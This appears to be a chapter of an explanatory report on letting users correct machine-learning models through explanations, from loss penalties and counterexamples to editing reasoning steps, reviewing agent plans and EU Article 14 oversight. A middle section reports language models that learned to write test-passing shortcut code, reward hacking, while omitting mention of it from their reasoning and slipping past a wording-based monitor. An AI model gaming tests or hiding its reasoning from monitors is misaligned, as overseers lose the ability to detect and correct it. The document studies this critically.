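Teso and Kersting tested counterexamples on pictures of clothing. Each picture had a small patch in one corner whose shade indicated the label in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without corrections, the model classified 48% of the test pictures correctly. Adding one counterexample for every training picture raised this to 82%. Software made these corrections by marking every misleading patch without error, which no real user would do for tens of thousands of pictures.

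The benefit also depended on the type of model. In another test, two rules about coloured squares were either both true or both false for every example, so labels alone could not distinguish them. Corrections clearly steered a classifier towards the chosen rule when it was designed to rely on few features, but had little effect on one that spreads its weight over many.

### Penalising the model's sensitivity

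A different method leaves the training cases as they are and changes what counts as a good fit. Training adjusts a model's parameters to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a term to the loss that grows when the model is sensitive to features the user has marked as irrelevant:

loss = −Σ yₙₖ · log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σ (Aₙᵢ · gₙᵢ)² + λ₂ Σ θⱼ²

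| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| yₙₖ | 1 if case n belongs to class k, otherwise 0 |
| ŷₙₖ | The probability that the model gives class k in case n |
| Aₙᵢ | 1 if the user marked feature i as irrelevant in case n, otherwise 0 |
| gₙᵢ | The model's sensitivity to feature i in case n |
| θⱼ | One of the model's parameters |
| λ₁, λ₂ | Settings for how much the second and third terms count |

The first and third terms are standard. The first is large when the model gives the right class a low probability, and the third keeps the parameters small. The second term depends on what users marked, and is zero for every feature that nobody marked. The sensitivity gₙᵢ is how fast the sum of the logarithms of the model's probabilities for all the classes changes as feature i changes slightly.

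Ross and colleagues set the penalty weight λ₁ to 1,000 in most of their experiments. At that setting, a sensitivity of 0.3 to one marked feature adds 90 to the loss, while a sensitivity of 0.03 adds only 0.9. Training therefore discourages the model from using the feature but doesn't forbid it, which leaves some room for incorrect marks. The method penalises sensitivity to irrelevant features but doesn't reward sensitivity to relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how sensitive the model should be to a relevant feature. In a clear-cut case, a slight change to that feature should hardly affect the prediction.

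In their main test, a grey square in the corner of each picture of a handwritten digit revealed the digit during training but was random in the test. A model normally gets 96% of the test digits right. With the misleading squares it got only 55%, but the penalty restored its normal accuracy. In another test, they combined measurements of tumours with irrelevant measurements of flowers. Average accuracy was 92%, but fell to 81% when they removed the flower data from the test set. With the penalty, removing the flower data made almost no difference.

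λ₁ is hard to choose. If it is far too high, the model ignores the right answers and only guesses. Developers normally pick the setting that gives the best accuracy on held-out data, but here that data may contain the same misleading squares, and the most accurate setting would then be one that lets the model use them. Ross and colleagues instead suggest raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal.

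They also propose a version for users who don't know which features are wrong. The software trains a model, marks the features it was most sensitive to, trains a second model with those marks, and so on. An expert then compares the models and picks the one with the best reasons. A loan officer could use this as a "try again" button, without saying what was wrong with the first explanation.

CAIPI works with any model, but the penalty works only with models whose sensitivities software can calculate. On the pictures of clothing, the penalty reached 85%. CAIPI did slightly better, but only with several counterexamples per picture.

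### Correcting words, opaque models and concepts

EluciDebug, a system that sorted messages by topic, was a predecessor of both methods. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues described it in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015). It showed users the important words behind each prediction, and users could correct the topic or say which words mattered for each topic. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports that people understood and corrected EluciDebug better than a system with neither explanations nor feedback on words. That comparison can't separate the effects of the two features.

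Feedback on words is easy to apply to a simple classifier. Smith-Renner and colleagues used one that learns how common each word is in emails about baseball and about hockey. When a user said that a word indicated hockey, the software raised the word's weight for hockey by 20% and lowered its weight for baseball by 20%. If these weights are the word's probabilities within each topic, this change multiplies the odds that an email containing the word is about hockey by 1.2 ÷ 0.8 = 1.5. Suppose the classifier gives odds of 3 to 1 that an email is about baseball, and the user says that three of its words indicate hockey. The odds for baseball fall to 3 ÷ 1.5³ ≈ 0.9, so the classifier now labels the email as hockey. The odds for every other email containing those words also shift towards hockey.

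Opaque models, such as deep neural networks, are harder to correct. *LIMEADE*, by Lee, Downey, Weld and colleagues, describes a general method for doing so, although Weld had earlier doubted such a method. The method turns advice about a feature into training examples. If a reader of scientific papers asks for less about a term, the software in effect labels material about that term as unwanted and retrains the recommender. The method improved the accuracy of image classifiers more than a comparison method did, and users of a paper recommender reported more control, trust and satisfaction.

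A heatmap can show that a model used the right object without showing which of the object's properties it used. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) used computer-generated scenes in which the large cubes that defined one class were always grey during training. A heatmap highlights the cube whether the model relies on its shape or its colour, so it gives the user no error to correct. The paper's model first describes each object by concepts such as size, shape and colour, then classifies the scene from those descriptions. The user can see that "grey" influenced the answer and tell the model to disregard it. This correction made the model more accurate on scenes with cubes of other colours.

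A user can also correct a concept for a single answer without changing the model. If the model misidentifies a blue cube as grey, changing "grey" to "blue" may change the answer for that scene, but the model will process the next scene exactly as before. An interface needs to make clear whether a correction changes the model or only the current answer.

*Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) describes a system that learns a readable program from people demonstrating an activity and talking it through. The system explains what it has learned with a narrated demonstration of its own, and users correct it in the same way. Of 20 users, 18 found it easy to correct. The corrections made the programs about 17% more complete on average, but the 7% gain in correctness could be due to chance. Most users had time for only one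 round of corrections, so more feedback might have helped.

### Users can correct only what they see

To correct a model by rejecting its explanation, a user must first see a fault in that explanation. In the test with tumours and flowers, the fall in accuracy proved that the model was using the flower measurements. But the only feature LIME identified as important was a tumour measurement, so a doctor who read that explanation would have approved it.

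CAIPI can also hide a fault because it picks the cases where the model's confidence is low. A model with a dependable shortcut may have high confidence in every case the shortcut affects. In the bank example, the model that uses only how people applied predicts all four files with full confidence. Including some randomly chosen cases would give the officer a chance to see one that the shortcut affects.

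Seeing an explanation also influences the feedback people give. In the experiments with emails, participants named the three most useful words in each message. With a weak classifier, 28% of their words matched the classifier's own if they had seen its explanation, compared with 21% if they had not. With a better classifier, the figures were 52% and 40%. Yet the explanations made no practical difference to the quality of the feedback. When Smith-Renner and colleagues later used it to update the models, average accuracy differed by less than 0.2 percentage points depending on whether participants had seen explanations.

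### One correction may not be enough

An officer who objects to one explanation usually wants the model to stop using the feature everywhere, but the software has only her marks on individual cases. In the experiment with coloured squares, Ross and colleagues needed marks on about 1,000 pictures, or 5% of the data, to switch the model from one rule to the other. Fifty were enough if the software included marked pictures in every training batch. One person could realistically mark fifty pictures, but the corners were irrelevant throughout this dataset. A word such as "bank" may be irrelevant in one document and essential in the next, so a mark on one document is weak evidence about the other.

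The model can also replace a rejected feature with another that carries the same information. If most online applications arrive at night, a model that is no longer allowed to use how people applied can use the time of day instead. When Ross and colleagues repeatedly forced models to find new reasons, accuracy stayed high on several datasets, which suggests that real data often support many different explanations. On the handwritten digits, the models stopped using the misleading squares after one round, but in some cases they had started using them again by the last round.

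### Acceptable explanations, unchanged behaviour

Training on users' objections rewards a model for explanations that users accept. Such training improves the model's behaviour only if the explanation and the behaviour have to change together.

The penalty on sensitivity ties the explanation to the model fairly closely, because the software calculates sensitivity from the model itself. But sensitivity measures only the effect of slight changes. If a model switches its answer when a patch's shade crosses 100, its sensitivity to the shade is zero at 50 and at 150, although the shade decides the answer. CAIPI's counterexamples can reveal this dependence because they change the feature by larger amounts. In the experiments by Ross and colleagues, test accuracy recovered, which shows that the model really had stopped depending on the squares.

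A language model's written reasoning has a much looser connection to its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a training run that accidentally penalised the model's written reasoning for shortcuts. A shortcut means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. The run was small and did not contribute to any product.

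Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, the model's use of words connected with shortcuts fell by 61%. But features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

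If the 26% reflects a rise in the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11 to about 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

No user rejected anything in Google's run, but a company that let users mark reasoning as unacceptable and trained its model on their verdicts would be applying the same kind of pressure on purpose. The model could satisfy those users by changing its behaviour or by leaving out the sentence they disliked, and they would have trouble telling which it had done.

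The same thing can happen when software objects instead of a person. *HACKTRACE* (2026) reports experiments in which a language model learned to write code while a monitor penalised cheating. One monitor judged the code by its wording. By step 240, most shortcuts had no comments, and the monitor missed 339 of 344. Cheating had returned, making up 46% of the solutions that passed the tests in training. A monitor that used the model's internal states did better. In a test with a larger model, cheating made up 4.0% of passing solutions with this monitor's penalty and 95.9% with no penalty.

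Such pressure doesn't always hide reasoning. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes earlier results as inconsistent, so Google's figures may not carry over to other models or penalties. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for accidents similar to Google's ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning). It argues that these accidents can make a model's deliberate misbehaviour look unintentional, but adds that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on reading the reasoning.

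### Feedback that had not changed anything yet

Smith-Renner and colleagues studied how being able to give feedback affects people, apart from any improvement the feedback brings. They ran two experiments with 180 people each. The classifier was right about 75% of the time in one experiment and about 95% of the time in the other. Participants reviewed 20 of their imaginary boss's emails, which the classifier had sorted into baseball and hockey. Half of the participants saw the three words that had influenced each prediction. A third could give no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the label, and a third named three important words.

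The classifier did not change during the review. Participants who gave feedback knew this, but the researchers told them it would learn from their feedback afterwards. The table shows how many people agreed that they would feel frustrated if they used the classifier for this job.

| Classifier | Explanation | No feedback | Feedback on labels | Feedback on words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% accurate | No | 50% | 27% | 23% |
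| 75% accurate | Yes | 73% | 62% | 48% |
| 95% accurate | No | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| 95% accurate | Yes | 23% | 27% | 10% |

With the weaker classifier, explanations increased frustration and lowered trust, while feedback had the opposite effects. The explanations often showed that the classifier was relying on silly words, so lower trust was a sensible reaction. Participants mostly complained about the faults themselves, although Smith-Renner and colleagues had expected the frustration to come from seeing faults without being able to fix them.

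With the better classifier, the differences in frustration could be due to chance. People who had to name important words without seeing an explanation trusted this classifier less than people who gave no feedback and saw no explanations. They may have wondered why such a good classifier needed their help.

Many people expected the classifier to improve whether or not they had taught it anything. In the first experiment, 76% of those who gave feedback on words expected improvement, compared with 59% of those who gave feedback on labels and 47% of those who gave none. Only 13% of the people who gave no feedback pointed out that the classifier had nothing to learn from. Explanations did not measurably change these expectations.

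After the experiments, the researchers applied the feedback and measured what it had achieved.

| | Weaker classifier | Better classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before feedback | 76.5% | 94.4% |
| After one person's feedback on labels | 83.6% | 95.1% |
| After one person's feedback on words | 86.2% | 95.8% |
| Average expected change, all participants (4 = none, 7 = much better) | 5.2 | 5.0 |

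Participants correctly expected feedback on words to help more than feedback on labels. But they also expected feedback to improve the better classifier nearly as much as the weaker one, when it actually improved the better one by about one percentage point and the weaker one by seven to ten.

### Whether having a say is a good reason to trust

Giving feedback can also make people think less of a system. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) asked people to review a simulated system that looked for objects in pictures. Those who gave feedback trusted the system less and thought it less accurate than those who did not, even when its accuracy improved over the session.

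The researchers extended this experiment in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026). The system looked for human faces, and its accuracy stayed at 80%. Some of the 107 participants only said whether each result was right, while others also deleted wrong boxes and drew new ones around missed faces. Half the participants believed that the system was learning from them. This belief had no measurable effect, but the people who redrew the boxes were more likely to think that the system had got worse. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember errors more easily after spending time fixing them.

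The paper's abstract also says that feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy. In the extended experiment, neither difference is statistically significant, although the difference in perceived accuracy comes close. The extended experiment reuses data from the first, so it isn't an independent confirmation.

The same paper reports two further experiments in which people adjusted the list of words behind a text classifier's predictions. Giving feedback had no measurable effect on trust or perceived accuracy, and everyone tended to think the classifier was improving, although it wasn't. Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference to subjectivity, since a missed face is plainly an error but people can reasonably disagree about which words matter most in a paragraph. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the tasks also differed in other ways.

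These results conflict less with the email experiments than they seem to. With the weaker email classifier, people who gave feedback on words trusted the classifier more than people who gave no feedback, but thought it was less accurate. Correcting errors may make people notice them more, while expecting the classifier to improve may raise their trust. The balance between these effects could vary by task.

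A small amount of control can also change what people do. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. How far they could adjust them made little difference. Using the algorithm was a good choice because it generally forecast better than they did. But a tiny adjustment does little to make an algorithm more accurate, so the same offer could presumably persuade people to use an algorithm that forecasts worse than they do.

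In Teso and Kersting's study, people had a better reason to change how much they trusted a program, because they had learned something about it. Seventeen students, who had no say in the training, watched three sessions in which the program learned to classify tiny pictures. Its predictions were identical in all three. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed that it had learned the right rule. When explanations showed it learning the right rule, 65% believed so, and when they showed that it had not, 12% did.

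The people who reviewed emails had less evidence that their feedback would help. They had only the researchers' word, and could not tell whether it would add ten percentage points or one. A bank could give its loan officers better evidence by running the corrected model on old loans and showing them which decisions had changed and how many of the changes were improvements.

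## Approving or editing reasoning steps before they take effect

Correcting a model through its explanations requires retraining, and the correction then affects every case. Some language-model interfaces offer a quicker control that affects only the current case. They pause after the model writes its reasoning or an agent writes its plan, so that the user can approve or edit the text before the model answers or the agent acts.

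### The edit-and-regenerate loop

In the earlier example, a loan officer asked a language model whether Ana could add a €320 monthly repayment to the €700 she already pays, under a cap of 40% of her €2,400 income. Suppose the model writes four steps and makes a mistake in the second.

| Step | First version | After the officer corrects step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana already repays €700 a month | Kept |
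| 2 | 40% of €2,400 is €1,060 | 40% of €2,400 is €960 |
| 3 | €1,060 − €700 leaves €360 for a new loan | €960 − €700 leaves €260 for a new loan |
| 4 | €320 is less than €360, so she can afford it | €320 is more than €260, so she can't afford it |

The loop behind this table has four stages:

1. The software divides the reasoning into steps and displays them.
2. The user approves them all, or edits, deletes or comments on one.
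3. The software keeps every step before the change as a checkpoint.
4. It sends the model the question, the kept steps and the user's change, and the model writes the rest again.

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) describes a system in which users comment on a faulty step and the model rewrites everything from that step on. *Co-CoT* (Yoo, 2025) proposes using an ordinary chat, where the model numbers its steps, asks whether the user wants to change any, and rewrites only those that depend on the change. This avoids rewriting sound steps needlessly, but the model has to work out which steps depend on the change. If it misses one, the reasoning becomes inconsistent.

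Yoo also suggests recording users' edits and favouring similar reasoning in future. Edits would then affect later cases, and the model might learn to write steps that users don't change, even if its reasoning is no better. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning illustrates this risk. The paper presents a design but does not test it on users.

A checkpoint helps only if the user finds the first wrong step. If the officer objects to step 3 because €360 looks too high, the software keeps the wrong limit of €1,060 from step 2. The model may then subtract €700 again and get the same €360. Deleting step 2 is also risky, because the model has to calculate the limit again and could repeat its mistake.

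### Edits that don't carry through to the answer

In the example, each step uses the result of the one before, so the correction reaches the answer. A language model doesn't necessarily work this way. It generates its answer from the question as well as the steps, and it may favour "yes" because people with steady jobs can usually afford small loans. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* that written reasoning comes with no guarantee that its steps, or the final answer, follow from each other. The officer could therefore correct the limit to €960 and still be told that Ana can afford the loan.

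The answer can also change for reasons unrelated to what the correction says. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so a second attempt may differ even if nobody edits anything. An edit also signals that the user is unhappy, which might be enough to make the model reverse its answer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model switches from "yes" to "no" in eight of ten attempts after the officer corrects the limit, in seven of ten after he rewords step 2 but leaves the false figure in place, and in three of ten without an edit. The corrected figure would then explain very little of the switching. Researchers can separate the effect of a correction from the effects of rewording and random variation by comparing all three conditions, or by planting a mistake in a correct step and checking whether the answer changes to match. The two user studies of step editing below included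 neither test.

Edits that add a missing fact are probably more dependable than edits that correct the logic. If the officer adds that Ana will finish paying off a car loan next month, the model has new information to use. However, he could have included that fact in his question.

### Hippo, a tree of reasoning steps

In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) present Hippo, an interface that shows DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as a tree of topics. A second model, GPT-4o, sorts the reasoning into branches and flags places where DeepSeek-R1 is guessing about the user, such as their holiday budget. Hippo pauses at these places and asks the user. Users can also edit, delete, add or regenerate any part of the tree, and DeepSeek-R1 then writes its answer from the updated reasoning.

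When the user points at a sentence in the answer, Hippo highlights the matching parts of the tree. GPT-4o chooses them by comparing meanings, so a highlight shows that two passages have related meanings, not that one produced the other.

Sixteen people used Hippo and a plain-text version, both of which let them edit the reasoning. They asked for advice on personal dilemmas, such as whether to step in when ageing parents can no longer manage their money, and then rated each version.

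| Rating (1 to 7) | Editable text | Hippo |
|---|---|---|
| Could easily control the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 |
| Was aware of the assumptions in it | 4.69 | 6.25 |
| Felt confident about own decision | 5.06 | 6.06 |
| Was satisfied with the response | 5.50 | 6.06 |
| Was cautious when reading the response | 3.56 | 4.31 |

The first three differences are statistically significant and the last two are not. The confidence result is fragile (p = 0.049) because participants gave nine ratings, and a difference on one of them could easily reach significance by chance.

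Both versions allowed editing, so something else must explain the difference in how much control people felt. With plain text, only four people typed in their own experiences or opinions, and one said, "I don't know where to start." Even with Hippo, people rarely changed the reasoning unless Hippo asked them a question, so the questions may have mattered more than the editing buttons. However, an early prototype that stopped at every step for confirmation demanded too much attention, and one participant took repeated questions as a sign that "the model is not that good".

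The study didn't measure whether participants made better decisions, which is very hard to do for dilemmas without a right answer. Greater confidence could be harmful if the decisions were no better. Seven participants said they read Hippo's final response more cautiously, but another seven said they read it less cautiously. One of the second group trusted the response to reflect their feedback, but a response that does so can still give bad advice.

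### Structured steps and the errors people caught

Schröppel measured performance using software that prompts a model to write each reasoning step as a small argument with a goal, premises and a partial result. Clicking on a premise highlights the earlier steps it came from. Eighty people each checked two correct and two incorrect solutions to school maths problems. One group saw the structured steps and the other saw ordinary reasoning. Anyone who thought a solution was wrong could comment on the faulty step and get a new version.

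| | Ordinary steps | Structured steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 5.69 | 6.09 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.43 | 5.83 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 6.03 | 6.13 |
| Solutions judged correctly at first | 68% | 62% |
| People who recognised at least one wrong solution | 24 of 43 | 13 of 37 |
| Wrong solutions repaired, among those people | 60% | 36% |

People found the structured steps significantly easier to use and more useful. Trust, first judgments and repairs did not differ significantly, though both performance measures were worse with the structured steps. The fifth row is calculated from the paper's sample sizes, and the paper doesn't analyse it. A gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in ten, so it suggests a possible problem but doesn't establish one. Neither group did well, given that calling every solution correct would have scored 50% on first judgments.

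Steps that repeat their own context made the solutions about three times as long, and Schröppel suspects that this length cancelled out the benefit of structure. The interactive formats that worked better in Zhou and colleagues' experiment kept the reasoning the same.

Even people who recognised a mistake often failed to get a correct solution. The table can't show whether their comments were unhelpful or the model failed to use good ones. A designer would need to know which, because clearer instructions might fix only the first problem.

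### Changing the strength of an argument

Freedman and colleagues avoid the second problem by using a fixed formula, rather than the language model, to reach the verdict. The model writes arguments for and against a claim and rates the strength of each from 0 to 1. The formula calculates the verdict from these ratings, so a user who edits a rating knows how the verdict will change.

The claim starts with a base score b, which is 0.5 if the system is neutral. With supporting arguments of strength s₁, s₂ and so on, and attacking arguments of strength a₁, a₂ and so on, the rule is

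S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

A = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…

strength of the claim = b + (1 − b)(S − A) if S is at least as large as A

strength of the claim = b − b(A − S) if A is larger

S is the combined support and A is the combined attack, and a side with no arguments counts as 0. The system labels the claim true if its strength is above 0.5. If an argument has supporting or attacking arguments of its own, the same rule adjusts that argument's strength first.

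For example, the claim "Ana can afford the loan" might have b = 0.5. The model supports it with "she has held her job for two years" (0.6) and attacks it with "her repayments would exceed the bank's limit" (0.9). The claim's strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.35, so the verdict is false. The loan officer knows that Ana's car loan ends next month, which will bring her repayments below the limit. He could enter this into the system in three ways.

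| The officer's change | Combined support | Combined attack | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Lower the attacking argument to 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Add the car loan as a second supporting argument (0.8) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Add the car loan as an attack on the attacking argument (0.8) | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

All three changes reverse the verdict, but the same fact with the same rating gives 0.51 or 0.71 depending on where he puts it. The last change represents the situation best, because the end of the car loan directly undermines the objection. A user who doesn't understand the rule might choose the weaker option and, with slightly different ratings, fail to reverse the verdict.

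Freedman and colleagues give a similar example. A user spots faulty reasoning in an argument against a claim and lowers the argument's rating from 0.9 to 0.5, which changes the verdict on the claim from false to true, the correct answer. They also prove that adding or strengthening an argument for a claim never lowers the claim's strength, and that adding or strengthening an argument against it never raises the claim's strength.

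This doesn't guarantee that every edit has an effect. If one attacking argument has strength 1, the combined attack is 1 however strong the others are, so weakening another one has no effect. Freedman and colleagues mention a different formula with a stricter guarantee.

The arguments and the formula produce the verdict, so the explanation is faithful about that part of the process. It doesn't explain why the model rated an argument at 0.9, or where the base score came from if the model supplied it. On a set of medical claims, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time when it answered directly. With one argument on each side and a neutral base score, the system was right 74% of the time. Using the model's own confidence in the claim as the base score raised this to 83%, but then much of the accuracy depends on a number that the arguments don't explain.

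Freedman and colleagues tested the system on claims but not with users. An officer who wants to approve Ana could lower the score of every objection until the claim passes, because the formula doesn't check whether an edit is justified. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) applies the same formula to decisions, with a separate tree of arguments for each option. At the bank, the options might be refusing Ana, lending her €9,000 and lending her €15,000.

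### Reviewing an agent's plan

When an agent can spend money or delete files, the user may want to step in before it acts. Magentic-UI, the web-browsing agent in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies of action logs, lets users edit the plan before the agent starts, take over the browser at any time, and approve or refuse an action that the agent couldn't undo. Someone buying museum tickets might change the plan to use the museums' own websites, take over when the agent gets stuck on a menu, and approve the payment.

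A plan is both an explanation and a set of instructions for the agent, so editing it should affect the outcome more reliably than editing a reasoning trace. However, the agent still has to turn the text into actions.

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether involving users in an AI agent's planning and execution helps. They gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit-card bill or booking flights, in a simulation with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo. Half of the initial plans had faults. The researchers randomly decided whether each participant could edit the plans and whether they could check and correct each action during execution.

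| | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality of the plans (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Tasks carried out correctly | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Trust in the result matched the result | 66% | 65% | 64% | 65% |

Editing made the plans slightly but significantly worse on average, mainly because people changed plans that were already perfect. Involvement did not consistently make the agent more successful, and people who took part in both stages found the work more demanding. Involvement also did not improve trust calibration. The last row excludes cases where editing made the plan worse, so those cases can't explain its result.

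Editing did help with one faulty plan. The agent could carry out only one action per step, but its plan for a currency exchange put two transactions into a single step, so the task failed unless someone split that step. Participants who could edit the plan succeeded in 10% to 13% of cases. Among those who couldn't edit it, 80% to 89% trusted the plan anyway.

He and colleagues also measured trust in the plans themselves, counting it as appropriate if a participant trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted any other. One weakness of this measure is that a plan's quality did not always match its result. When the agent worked alone, a faulty plan for the credit-card task led to the right result 78% of the time, while a perfect plan for a trip to Japan did so only 6% of the time. Someone who trusted the first plan and distrusted the second would usually have been right about both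 outcomes, but the measure would count both judgments as wrong. Trust in the finished result is a better measure, and involvement made no difference to that either.

The trip to Japan also shows that an agent's actions can differ from an approved plan. The plan was fine, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, which approving or editing the plan couldn't prevent. When people could correct individual actions, the success rate rose significantly, to about 23%, but most trips were still wrong.

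GPT-3.5-turbo is far weaker than current models, so these success rates are weak evidence about today's agents. Unnecessary edits could well do more harm now, because better agents write more plans that need no changes. The faults that remain may also be harder for users to see.

### Approving one action after another

Asking for approval before each action should catch mistakes that a plan doesn't reveal, but only if people read what they approve. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying close attention to the requests.

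In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode", which no longer asks the user to approve every action, the default on several of its plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had been approving 97% of requests. An attentive user would do the same if 97% of requests were harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless. To judge how attentive users are, researchers need to know how they respond to dangerous requests.

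According to an article on the website Hyrax, testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier did not get worse over a session.

These figures support a product change that Anthropic wanted to make, and they omit how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands. A classifier that blocked nearly everything would also catch most of the dangerous commands. The decline over a session is stronger evidence because it compares testers only with other testers. It suggests that users would stay more attentive if they were asked less often, for example only before actions that the system can't undo, as in Magentic-UI. But even the testers who had seen few requests missed about five in six dangerous commands.

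According to Hyrax, users of Claude Code reject plans 39% of the time, much more often than they reject single actions. Hyrax concludes that developers read plans carefully and approve single actions by reflex. Another explanation is that a plan gives people more to disagree with. A developer may also reject a sound plan because she has changed her mind about what she wants. In the experiment by He and colleagues, most participants trusted faulty plans they had been asked to judge, which is a reason for caution about Hyrax's conclusion.

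### Approving an explanation or overriding an output

Approving an explanation and accepting an output are separate decisions, though many interfaces have one button for both. Suppose the bank's model refuses Ana and the screen shows missed payments as the main reason. The officer could respond in four ways.

| | Lets the refusal stand | Overrides the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the explanation | "That was the reason, and it's a good one" | "That was the reason, but she was in hospital at the time" |
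| Rejects the explanation | "That wasn't the main reason, but refusing her is still right" | "That wasn't the main reason, and we should lend to her" |

A single "Approve" button can't record the top-right or bottom-left response. If the bank later used the clicks to judge its model, it would confuse complaints about explanations with complaints about decisions.

Editing the reasoning also differs from overriding the output. After an edit, the model writes a new answer, which may still be a refusal. An override is more dependable for a single case because it decides the outcome directly, so Ana gets her loan whatever the model writes.

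European Union law requires the ability to override. Article 14 of the AI Act covers systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a form that enables the people overseeing them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
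- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever tools are available;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

None of this requires a button for approving, rejecting or editing an explanation. A bank's software could meet the fourth requirement by letting officers change a refusal to an approval. Letting them edit the model's reasoning would not meet it if the model's final answer were still binding. The article gives these powers to the officer, so Ana would have to ask him to use them.

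Awareness of overreliance is a weak safeguard by itself, because someone who knows about it can still approve the next request without reading it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify each identification separately before anyone acts on it, though exceptions are possible for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

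Article 14 does not apply yet. Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The amended Article 113, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, postpones the part of the Act that contains Article 14. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.
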